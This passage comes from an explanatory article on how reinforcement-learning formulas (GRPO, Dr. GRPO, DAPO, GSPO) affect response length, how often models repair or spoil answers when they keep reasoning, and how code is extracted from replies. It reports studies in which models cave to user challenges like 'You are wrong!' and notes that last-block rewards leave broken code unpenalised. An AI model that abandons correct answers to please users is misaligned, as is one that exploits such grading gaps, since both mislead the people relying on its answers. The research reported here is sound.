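The correction that Liu, Chen and colleagues propose is to remove the division. They start from the goal of maximizing the expected reward and work out which direction of change increases it fastest:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\,\big(R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)\big)\right]$$

Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right") does not divide by the length of a response or the standard deviation of the rewards. In code, it divides by a fixed number instead, such as the maximum permitted length, so each token in a 100-token wrong answer has the same weight as each token in a 1,000-token one.

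Removing the standard deviation changes how questions are weighted by difficulty, not by response length. If one of eight responses is right, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the differences in reward by about 3, compared with 2 if four are right. The division therefore gives more weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model than to those it gets right about half the time.

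Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics questions. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. They kept growing under GRPO after the gains in reward had slowed, but levelled off under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same.

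The comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO is fairly direct evidence that GRPO lengthens wrong answers for no benefit. However, Dr. GRPO made two changes at once, so the comparison cannot show how much of the effect came from each. The growth in response length under Dr. GRPO is just as informative, because it happened without any division by length. The obvious explanation is that longer reasoning earned more reward, at least early in training.

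The same researchers also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7B model, which averaged 51.4% on the five benchmarks. Two comparable models from other groups averaged 46.6% and 48.0%. This comparison is weak evidence about the averaging rule because the training recipes differed in other ways too.

### How large the effect is

R1-Zero's incorrect responses were about eight times as long as the base model's, at 8,206 characters against 1,039. Its correct responses also grew about eightfold. If the averaging rule had been the main cause, the incorrect responses should have grown faster. The comparison is rough because R1-Zero solved many questions that the base model failed, so its correct responses include more answers to hard questions. Still, it gives no sign that the averaging rule caused most of the growth.

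Wrong responses were longer than right ones in both models, including the base model, which had never gone through GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that harder questions require more working and also produce more errors. A length gap between right and wrong answers is therefore not by itself evidence of the bias.

Training one model with several formulas gives better evidence. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) did this with a small Qwen3 base model, and GRPO's averaging was one of two methods that left wrong answers much longer than right ones. *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured answer lengths on 100 school mathematics questions at an early and a late stage of GRPO training. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right ones stayed at 212. This growth is in the expected direction but is only 5%. The GRPO models in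 that study got more than 80% of such questions right, so the average for wrong answers was probably calculated from 20 responses or fewer.

Dividing by length can also shorten responses. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes training a model to find the objects in crowded images, where a longer response lists more objects. Early in training, short responses were more likely to have a positive advantage, and the division gave each of their tokens extra weight. Training therefore pushed the model toward listing fewer objects, although the task required it to list more. Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor removed this effect too.

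### The dispute over averaging

The other common remedy comes from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. DAPO divides the group's summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so each of those tokens counts equally, as in Dr. GRPO. But Dr. GRPO uses the same divisor for every group, while DAPO's divisor is larger for groups with long responses.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object that this replaces one bias with another. Suppose *k* of the *G* responses are right. Let $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ be the average lengths of right and wrong responses, and let *N* be the total number of tokens. If $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ stand for the average contribution of a token in right and wrong responses before multiplying by the advantage, averaging over all tokens gives

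$$J_{\text{token}} \propto \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+ - \bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\right)$$

while averaging within each response first, as GRPO does, gives

$$J_{\text{response}} \propto \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\left(\bar\delta_+ - \bar\delta_-\right)$$

The averages in the second formula count each response once, regardless of length. When all tokens count equally, right and wrong answers are each weighted by their average length, so if wrong answers are three times as long as right ones, they have three times the influence on the update. GRPO's averaging keeps the influence of right and wrong answers equal, but only by giving less weight to each token of a long response.

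The compromise that Huang and colleagues propose averages over all tokens of the right responses, does the same separately for the wrong ones, and then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of responses on each side:

$$J_{\text{balanced}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{k}{G}\,L_+ + \frac{G-k}{G}\,L_-\right]$$

$L_+$ and $L_-$ are the two averages, with the advantages included. The table applies the three rules to a group with two right answers of 200 tokens each and two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens. It includes the division by *G*, so the GRPO weights are a quarter of those given earlier.

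| Rule | Per token, 100-token wrong answer | Per token, 1,000-token wrong answer | All right answers | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each response first (GRPO) | −0.0025 | −0.00025 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Over all tokens (DAPO) | −0.00067 | −0.00067 | +0.27 | −0.73 |
| Balanced | −0.00045 | −0.00045 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

The balanced rule removes the advantage that one wrong answer gets from being longer than another. Length still has some effect, because if all the wrong answers doubled in length, each of their tokens would carry half the penalty.

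Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "bias". Liu, Chen and colleagues call a formula biased if it departs from the direction that increases expected reward fastest. By that standard, long wrong answers should have more total influence, since they contain more choices the model could make differently. Huang and colleagues call it a bias when right and wrong answers have unequal influence. Such an imbalance can make training unstable, which is a good practical reason to avoid it, but it does not reward a model for writing longer wrong answers.

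To compare the rules, Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks of mathematics and code. These are the average accuracies at the end of training:

| Model and training set | Within each response first | Over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
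| Qwen3 1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The balanced rule did best in three of the four cases. Huang and colleagues conclude that averaging over all tokens suits the first model, whose responses vary widely in length, and that averaging within responses suits the second, whose wrong answers are much longer than its right ones. The final scores only partly support this, because averaging over all tokens did worst for the first model on DAPO-17k. Most of the differences between rules are also small compared with the one to five percentage points that every run lost between its best and final scores. The accuracy and stability results are a reason to try the balanced rule, but they do not show which rule produces the least unnecessary text.

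### Advice that points the wrong way

Developers may find practical advice that contradicts Dr. GRPO. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) blames averaging over all tokens for responses that grow longer without becoming more accurate, and recommends averaging within each response first. This is GRPO's original rule, which Dr. GRPO removes, yet Verma presents it as a fix for the same bias that Dr. GRPO was built to correct.

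Under the rule Verma recommends, a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly, because each token of a 1,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. Verma attributes this effect to counting all tokens equally, but in that case tokens in both answers have the same weight. The book is right that long responses have more total influence when all tokens count equally, which is the imbalance Huang and colleagues describe, but the chapter offers no experiment showing that this makes responses longer.

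An earlier chapter of the same book correctly describes Dr. GRPO as a way to stop long wrong answers from diluting their own penalty. It also advises developers to check the order in which their code takes its averages, because papers and software use "token-level loss" in different senses. Checking that order shows that the book's later recommendation lets long wrong answers dilute their penalty again.

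### The sequence-level variant, GSPO

Liu, Yin and colleagues agree that GRPO's averaging is biased but consider the effect on training "not very significant", because right and wrong answers usually contribute about equally to an update. If two of eight responses are right, the advantages add up to 2 × 1.73 = 3.46 for the right responses and 6 × 0.58, also about 3.46, in the opposite direction for the wrong ones. The pressure towards short right answers therefore roughly offsets the pressure towards long wrong ones. They did not test this by training a model with GRPO both with and without the division. Their argument also concerns responses as a whole, so wrong answers could still become longer while right ones become shorter.

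They found a stronger effect in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant that developers use to make training more stable for *mixture-of-experts* models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. GSPO replaces the separate ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

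and maximizes

$$J_{\text{GSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\left(s_i\hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(s_i,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\right)\right]$$

GSPO's exponent $1/|y_i|$ has the same effect as GRPO's division, so tokens in long responses again have less weight. Once the ratio for a response passes the clipping limit, all its tokens drop out of the update. Training raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones, so right answers reach the upper limit and wrong ones the lower. Liu, Yin and colleagues set these limits at 1.0025 and 0.998, following a common practice of leaving more room above than below. More wrong answers therefore drop out, right answers dominate the update, and the pressure towards shorter responses outweighs the pressure towards longer ones. When they trained the same image-reading model with each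 method, changing only the formula, its responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length. The change in $s_i$ with respect to the model's parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta s_i = \frac{s_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

so multiplying by $|y_i|$ cancels the division. Dr. GRPO's correction made wrong answers shorter, but this one made responses much longer. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, also rose:

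| Model | Average length, GSPO → LUSPO | Accuracy on AIME 2024, GSPO → LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2,611 → 3,940 | 11.8% → 14.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, mixture of experts | 6,757 → 11,014 | 76.7% → 83.6% |

In this case, the biased formula apparently suppressed reasoning that the models needed. Liu, Yin and colleagues go further and treat the faster growth in length as a sign of greater ability. The accuracy figures support that conclusion for these two models, but length alone would not have been enough evidence, since the small Qwen model's responses under GRPO kept growing after its reward had almost stopped rising.

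## What happens when a model continues after reaching an answer

A model that keeps writing after reaching an answer may correct a wrong answer or change a right one to a wrong one. A longer response leaves more room for both, whatever made it long. The effect on accuracy depends on how often each change happens and how many answers were right initially.

### The break-even accuracy

Suppose a share *a* of a model's first answers are right. When the model continues, it repairs a wrong answer with probability *r* and spoils a right one with probability *s*. Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the total, so accuracy changes by

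$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

The gains and losses cancel out when *a* equals

$$a^* = \frac{r}{r+s}$$

Continuing helps a model whose accuracy is below this value and hurts one whose accuracy is above it. If *r* is 0.20 and *s* is 0.05, the break-even accuracy is 0.8:

| First answers right, out of 1,000 | Repaired | Spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 80 | 30 | +5 points |
| 800 | 40 | 40 | none |
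| 900 | 20 | 45 | −2.5 points |

This model is four times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to change a given right answer to a wrong one. If 90% of its initial answers are right, continuing still lowers its accuracy, because it has nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

If the model keeps revising and the two rates stay the same, its accuracy approaches $a^*$ whether it starts above or below that value. In the example, each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so a model that starts at 60% rises to 65% and then to about 69%, while one that starts at 90% falls towards 80%. Miranda's formula for the share of time a model spends on track has the same form for the same reason.

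### Longer replies to a challenge

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both rates while varying how much a model could write. Lee tested Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with its reasoning mode off, and OLMo 2 7B. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU, which covers exam subjects from law to physics, and from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. Each model first gave a letter without any working. The user then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could reply freely in up to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens, and then had to choose a letter again.

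| Model and questions | Token limit | First answers right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 points |
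| Qwen3 4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 85.9% | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 85.9% | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0% | 27.3% | 16.9% | +1.2 points |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 33.7% | 19.7% | +2.2 points |

With the higher limit, Qwen3 4B repaired 43% of its wrong answers on MMLU, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. It also reversed itself more often. About 237 of 1,000 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, compared with about 97 with the lower limit. Lee used the same questions with both limits, so harder questions cannot explain the difference. Longer replies led to more reversals, but most of the additional ones were improvements.

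The gains with 1,024 tokens are statistically clear for the Qwen3 models but not for OLMo. With 96 tokens, only the loss for Qwen3 8B is statistically clear. Accuracy fell with 1,024 tokens only for OLMo on ARC-Challenge. That 1.2-point drop could be chance, but it fits the break-even rule because the model started at 76.6%, above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%.

All these reversals followed a user's challenge, so the rates do not show how often models change their answers unprompted. The models also gave their first answers without any working, so a long reply was their first chance to reason about the question. Some of the corrections probably came from that reasoning and would have happened without an objection. A neutral request to work through the question again would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the challenge.

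OLMo opened about 80% of its long replies on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right", but it changed only 20% of its right answers. Many of these replies must therefore concede the user's point and then give the same answer letter again, which comes close to self-contradiction.

### Steering against giving in

Lee calls abandoning a right answer under a challenge *caving*, and tried to prevent it with activation steering, the technique Yang and Jia used to produce retractions. Lee pushed the model's hidden states along the average difference between states that preceded keeping a right answer and states that preceded abandoning one. In Qwen3 4B, a strong push reduced caving from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced repairs of wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy did not improve.

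The push had little effect on Qwen3 8B, and in OLMo it did no better than a push in a random direction. Lee also tried applying the push only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. This gained at most 0.4 points of accuracy for Qwen3 4B, though a perfect classifier would have gained 6.9, so the difficulty is in identifying which answers to protect.

Lee ran most of the steering tests without letting the models reason before their second answer, to save computing time. Another of Lee's experiments suggests that steering might work differently in longer replies. Lee trained a probe to predict which wrong answers a model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The probe's scores improved the second prediction when replies were short, but not when they could run to 1,024 tokens. A general tendency to change answers seems to drive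 both kinds of change in short replies, while the outcome in longer replies seems to depend more on what the model works out.

### "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

The wording of a challenge can matter as much as the length of the reply. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged each answer with "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. The table shows the share of initially wrong answers that the models repaired and the share of initially right answers that they spoiled.

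| Model | First answers right | Repaired, "Are you sure?" | Spoiled, "Are you sure?" | Repaired, "You are wrong!" | Spoiled, "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 23% | 1% | 35% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 9% | 54% | 16% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% | 14% | 7% | 16% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5% | 9% | 8% | 14% | 19% |

Claude's accuracy barely changed after "Are you sure?" but fell by 41 points after "You are wrong!" Saadat and Nemzer attribute this to deference to the user. Deference explains GPT-5.2's results less well, since its accuracy fell by 33 points after "Are you sure?" and only 9.5 after "You are wrong!" For both models, the wording greatly affected how many right answers they abandoned but had little effect on how many wrong answers they corrected.

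After being told "You are wrong!", Llama 4 Scout was more likely to change a given right answer to a wrong one than to correct a given wrong one. It still gained two points, because it started with 127 wrong answers and only 73 right ones. A test that counts only the right answers a model abandons would miss this gain. The correction rates are rough estimates, especially for Gemini, which had only 31 wrong answers, and none of the four models is current.

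Neither challenge gives the model a reason to change its answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model sees an argument for a different answer but the user doesn't object. They had models write arguments for wrong options in MMLU questions. They then asked a model the question in a new conversation and, if it answered correctly, showed it an argument for one of the wrong options. With their reasoning modes off, seven models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5 35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%.

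The length of the argument made little difference on average. One-sentence arguments succeeded 48.4% of the time and ten-sentence arguments 50.2%, although two of the smaller Qwen models were persuaded about ten percentage points more often by the longer ones. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the success rate for all seven models, by 7.1 percentage points on average. This is some evidence that models give extra weight to reasoning presented as their own, even when it is wrong.

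Nikeghbal and colleagues measured only changes from right to wrong, so their rates don't measure the net effect of a model's openness to arguments. A model that accepted every argument would get the worst possible score on this test, but it would also correct every wrong answer when given a good argument against it.

Models also correct some answers and spoil others when they are simply asked to review them. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) had six models revise their answers for up to five rounds. On multiple-choice questions, the models rarely corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. When they answered the same questions in their own words, most of the corrections came in the first round or two. Later rounds spoiled more right answers, and accuracy often levelled off or fell. A calculation that keeps *r* and *s* fixed is therefore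 likely to overestimate what later rounds can add.

### Changes of answer inside a reasoning trace

In a reasoning trace, a model can change its answer without being asked. Early work mainly examined wasted text. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that reasoning models wrote tens or hundreds of times as much as other models on trivial problems, with little gain in accuracy. Researchers called this *overthinking*. More recent studies locate where an answer first appears and track what happens to it.

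Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what eight reasoning models did after reaching a possible answer, using five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every possible answer in each trace, and people who checked a sample judged 94% of the identifications correct. Over 90% of the passages between one possible answer and the next confirmed the earlier answer. For most models, fewer than 2% of the passages changed a wrong answer to a right one.

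That 2% is a share of all such passages, including the many that follow a right answer, so it is not the repair rate *r*. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, so repairs outnumbered spoiled answers. The models also did more checking on the easier problems, where the break-even rule suggests they had least to gain.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) measured from a slightly different point, the first step at which a model would already give its final answer, right or wrong. In five models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after that step. A later check that confirms the answer has still tested it, because nobody knew beforehand that the answer would pass. The text after that step looks like padding in hindsight because someone who knows how the trace ends could delete most of it.

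Such checks also seem to be useful for training. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after the first possible answer, and on traces cut off after the sixth. Both sets had the same number of tokens, so the set with longer traces covered only about half as many problems. The models trained on longer traces were still about 4 points more accurate. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and better correction added only 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with several checks shows the model different ways to solve the same problem.

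### How often further reasoning spoils a right answer

Estimates of how often models lose a right answer this way vary widely. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after every line and forced the model to answer from what it had written so far. They counted everything after the first right answer as overthinking, which they call *verbose* if the final answer was still right and *harmful* if it was wrong.

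In two text-only reasoning models, harmful overthinking affected 20% to 22% of questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 33% of the AIME 2025 competition problems. Caldarella and colleagues also tested models that read images, and sorted 4,842 harmful cases by cause. The main cause was more often a misread image or a conclusion that did not follow, and seldom a mistake in arithmetic. One question asked which species would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. The model first gave the right answer, krill, then changed it to herring, even though it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase.

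Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found much lower rates. They compare two probabilities at the same point in a trace. One, $\pi_t$, is the chance that the answer would be right if the model stopped there. The other, $\Phi_t$, is the chance that the final answer will be right if it continues. Stopping changes accuracy by

$$\pi_t - \Phi_t$$

Deciding whether a model should continue therefore requires comparing the chance that its final answer will be right with the chance that its current answer is right. For example, two traces might each have a 50% chance of ending in a right answer. If the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first trace and a 25% chance in the second, continuing lowers the chance of a right answer in the first and raises it in the second.

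Zhou and colleagues measured this difference in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Every 512 tokens, they had the model answer a mathematics problem from its trace so far. They found 379 traces in which it gave a right answer early, and generated four new continuations from the first point where it did. Continuing reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but in 348 of the 379 traces all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. In the 12 traces that had originally ended in a wrong answer, only 48% of the new continuations ended in a right one, compared with 98% in the rest.

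How often researchers ask for an answer probably matters more to the gap between the two studies than difficulty, which does not seem to explain it. Even on olympiad problems, where the small model got only 49% right, 3.8% of its traces went from an early right answer to a wrong final one. One model that Caldarella and colleagues tested wrote traces averaging 125 lines on GPQA, which has four options per question. If the forced answer changes often enough, it will land on the right option at some point by luck. When Zhou and colleagues asked twice as often, the number of lost right answers in 240 traces rose from five to seven.

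Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck as an explanation, because harmful overthinking was more common on free-response questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. This is a fair point, but the two kinds of question may differ in other ways. A right answer that a model is forced to give partway through its reasoning is also weak evidence that it had settled on that answer.

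Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how misleading forced answers can be. At 90 points where the small model had a right answer, they inserted a sentence announcing an error and proposing a wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32% of the time. When they let the model continue, 94% of its final answers were right, about the same as without the insertion. Sinha and colleagues' experiments had left open whether a reasoning model could recover from a mistake in the middle of its current trace, and in this experiment even a small model usually did.

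### Why long responses are wrong more often

Wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning, but length need not be the cause. As Liu, Chen and colleagues suggested about R1-Zero, hard questions can produce both. In the following invented example, longer responses are more accurate on easy questions and on hard ones:

| | Short responses that are right | Long responses that are right |
|---|---|---|
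| Easy questions | 81 of 90 (90%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Hard questions | 2 of 10 (20%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| All questions | 83 of 100 (83%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |

Overall, the long responses look far worse, only because most of them answer hard questions.

The same problem affects graphs that show accuracy falling as a model reasons for longer, because they often include only the traces still running at each length. Suppose four traces are running, and three of them currently have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining traces drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

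Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects exactly. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if a trace gives the right answer after *T* tokens and 0 otherwise, let $\tau$ be the length at which the trace ends, and let $M(T)$ be the average of $A(T)$ over traces still running at *T*. Between *T* and a later point *T′*, the average changes by

$$M(T') - M(T) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T') - A(T) \mid \tau \ge T']}_{\text{answers that change}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] - \mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T]}_{\text{traces that finish}}$$

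The first term is the number of wrong answers repaired minus the number of right answers spoiled in the same traces over time, so it is the break-even calculation applied to a reasoning trace. The second term depends only on which traces are left.

For the small DeepSeek model, accuracy among traces still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Changes of answer raised it by 8.5 points, but the exit of finished traces lowered it by 16.8. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in five other reasoning models, except that accuracy among running traces rose in one of them. The evidence is weaker for very long traces. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, changes of answer added an estimated 7.9 points, but the margin of error includes a small loss. All the models in the study have at most 8 billion parameters.

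Finished traces may also account for some of the decline that Caldarella and colleagues report. In their models for images, the chance that the answer was still right fell to about 20% roughly 100 lines after the first correct answer. The average trace was much shorter than that, so the 20% figure probably comes from unusually difficult questions.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) compared correct and wrong traces of equal length, using 960 AIME traces from a small Nemotron model, and found more unproductive self-reflection in the wrong ones. Even at equal length, harder problems could cause both the self-reflection and the errors. Backtracking is not a reliable sign of failure either. In one group of AIME 2024 traces, *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found it in at least 93% of the correct traces and almost all of the wrong ones. The timing differed more, with the first backtrack typically coming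 after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones.

### When longer training runs past the best length

A better test of length is to vary it while keeping the questions the same. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* did this by training three small models with length penalties of different strengths. In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of one Qwen3 model got 24.7% right with about 6,600 tokens per response, while a version trained without a penalty got 19.5% with more than 12,000. One of the models showed the same pattern on programming tasks.

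The explanation lies in how the answers spread out. If a model answers the same question many times, one can check whether its most common answer is right. As responses got longer, the most common answer was right on more questions, even where the accuracy of individual responses had stopped rising. A small invented example, with ten responses to each of two questions, shows how this can happen:

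| | Right answers, question 1 | Right answers, question 2 | Responses that are right | Questions with the right most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter responses | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10, with the same wrong answer in the other 6 | 70% | 1 of 2 |
| Longer responses | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 65% | 2 of 2 |

With longer responses, the model gives the right answer to the second question more often than any other answer, but it also moves away from the right answer to the first. The extra length helps someone who takes a majority vote over many responses but leaves a user who sees only one slightly worse off.

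This is stronger evidence about length than a comparison of long and short responses to different questions. But each penalty produced a different model, and the models may differ in other learned habits besides length. The peak therefore shows that a training method can lengthen responses past the point where extra length helps, but it does not prove that cutting a given response short would improve it.

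### Keeping a poor first attempt

A model that never changes its answers keeps the correct ones but also never fixes the wrong ones. When Lee made OLMo answer the challenge immediately, without reasoning first, it changed none of its answers, right or wrong. Reasoning models can also fail to recover from an early mistake. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when the first step of a trace is wrong, the final answer usually is too.

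Current models show a similar weakness in ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the October 2026 results, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and reuse existing ideas.

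A research plan can be mediocre without being wrong, so the break-even rule fits this case only loosely. Here, a repair is a better second draft, and a spoiled answer is a worse draft that replaces the first. Hong's finding does not show how much the models would have gained from another attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they might not have recognised a better draft if they had written one.

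## What contradiction and padding do to generated code

A person who reads the whole reply about the `average` function can see that the second version replaces the first. A program that tests the reply usually loses this information, because it keeps the code and discards the sentence that begins with "Actually". Developers use such programs to score models and to reward them during training. Someone who copies the first function from a chat window without reading on also misses the correction.

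### Choosing which code to run

Chatbots usually mark a block of code with a line of three backticks above and below it. A reply can contain several blocks, so a test program needs a rule for picking one, and projects use different rules. *LLMSecCode* (2024), which evaluates models on secure coding, takes the first block, because automatically combining several blocks into a program would be very hard. The experiment that *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) re-examines takes the last block, both in its measurements and in the reward it gives for running code. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), which tests how models learn to use unfamiliar programming interfaces, looks for the longest block that is valid Python.

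The table applies these rules to the opening reply and to two variations of it.

| What follows the retraction | First block | Last block | Longest block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete corrected function | Withdrawn function | Corrected function | Corrected function |
| Only the corrected line | Withdrawn function | A line that defines no function | Withdrawn function |
| The corrected function, then an example of its use | Withdrawn function | The example alone | Corrected function |

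No rule for choosing which code block to test works in all three cases. Taking the first block fails whenever a model corrects itself, but works when a reply gives a solution and then adds examples. If the tests include an empty list, the same reply can pass or fail depending on the rule.

Rewarding only the last code block in training also leaves the model with no penalty for putting a broken function above it.

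In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, the choice of block hardly affected whether one model's code was valid. Its last block was valid in 33.10% of samples, and at least one block was valid in 33.12%. But a validity check would accept either version of `average`, including the withdrawn one, because both are valid Python.

Separating code from the text around it can make a much larger difference. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) tests how well models translate programs from one language to another. Codestral, a model specialised in code, scored below 25% when the benchmark's software only removed formatting marks, because more than half of its successful translations also contained prose. It averaged 56% with a method that distinguishes code from prose and repairs missing formatting marks.

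Reasoning left in a response can also make the code harder to extract. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models 164 short Python problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 73.2% on the first attempt, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86.6%. Arimbur attributes Pro's low score to reasoning in its responses, which sometimes interfered with extraction. *LibEvoBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet models also leaked reasoning into their answers, which caused slightly more extraction failures.

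A low score can therefore mean that a model wrote bad code, or that it wrote good code that the software did not find. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) records which extraction method handled each response, so that researchers can tell formatting failures from reasoning failures. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) tests a reply without any code block as if it were code, and the reply fails. A separate audit labels the reply invalid, which distinguishes it from code that runs but gives wrong results.

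### Too many answers to hardware questions

People who read the whole reply avoid these extraction problems but have to work through all of it. Hu, Chen and colleagues studied this in *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) with questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify digital circuits. Software tools turn the code into physical hardware, so engineers may discover a mistake only late in the design process.

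The researchers collected 6,246 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and sampled 363 of them. Each question had an *accepted answer*, chosen by the person who asked it. One of four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Qwen3.5 or DeepSeek-V4) answered each question without special instructions. Nineteen engineers with one to three years of experience then compared the model's answer with the accepted one.

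| Engineers' judgment | Expert answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Verbose | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| Easier to read than the other answer | 35.1% | 58.3% |

A "verbose" answer includes unnecessary background, summaries or digressions, which is padding in the sense used here. A "redundant" answer contains repeated, overlapping or off-topic solutions in the part that answers the question. This is less clearly padding, because a model that can't run the circuit may have good reason to suggest more than one possible cause of a bug. Redundancy was worst in requests for new code and in debugging.

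The engineers preferred the model's answer for readability in 58.3% of cases and saw no difference in another 6.6%. They also called 69.1% of the model's answers verbose, so they must have judged at least a quarter of its answers both verbose and easier to read than the expert's. Raters like these could reinforce length bias in preference training even though they recognise padding when asked about it.

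The questionnaire showed which answer came from an expert, so the study was not blind. Only one engineer judged most of the questions, although a second person relabelled some of them and agreed 91.5% of the time on average. These weaknesses make the exact percentages less certain, but they are unlikely to explain gaps of more than 60 points.

### Why 49% is not an error rate

In 49% of cases, the model's answer did not fully cover the accepted one. This is not the share of wrong answers, since 41.3% covered it partly and only 7.7% missed it completely. Many hardware questions also have several good solutions, and an answer that proposes a different working circuit still counts towards the 49%.

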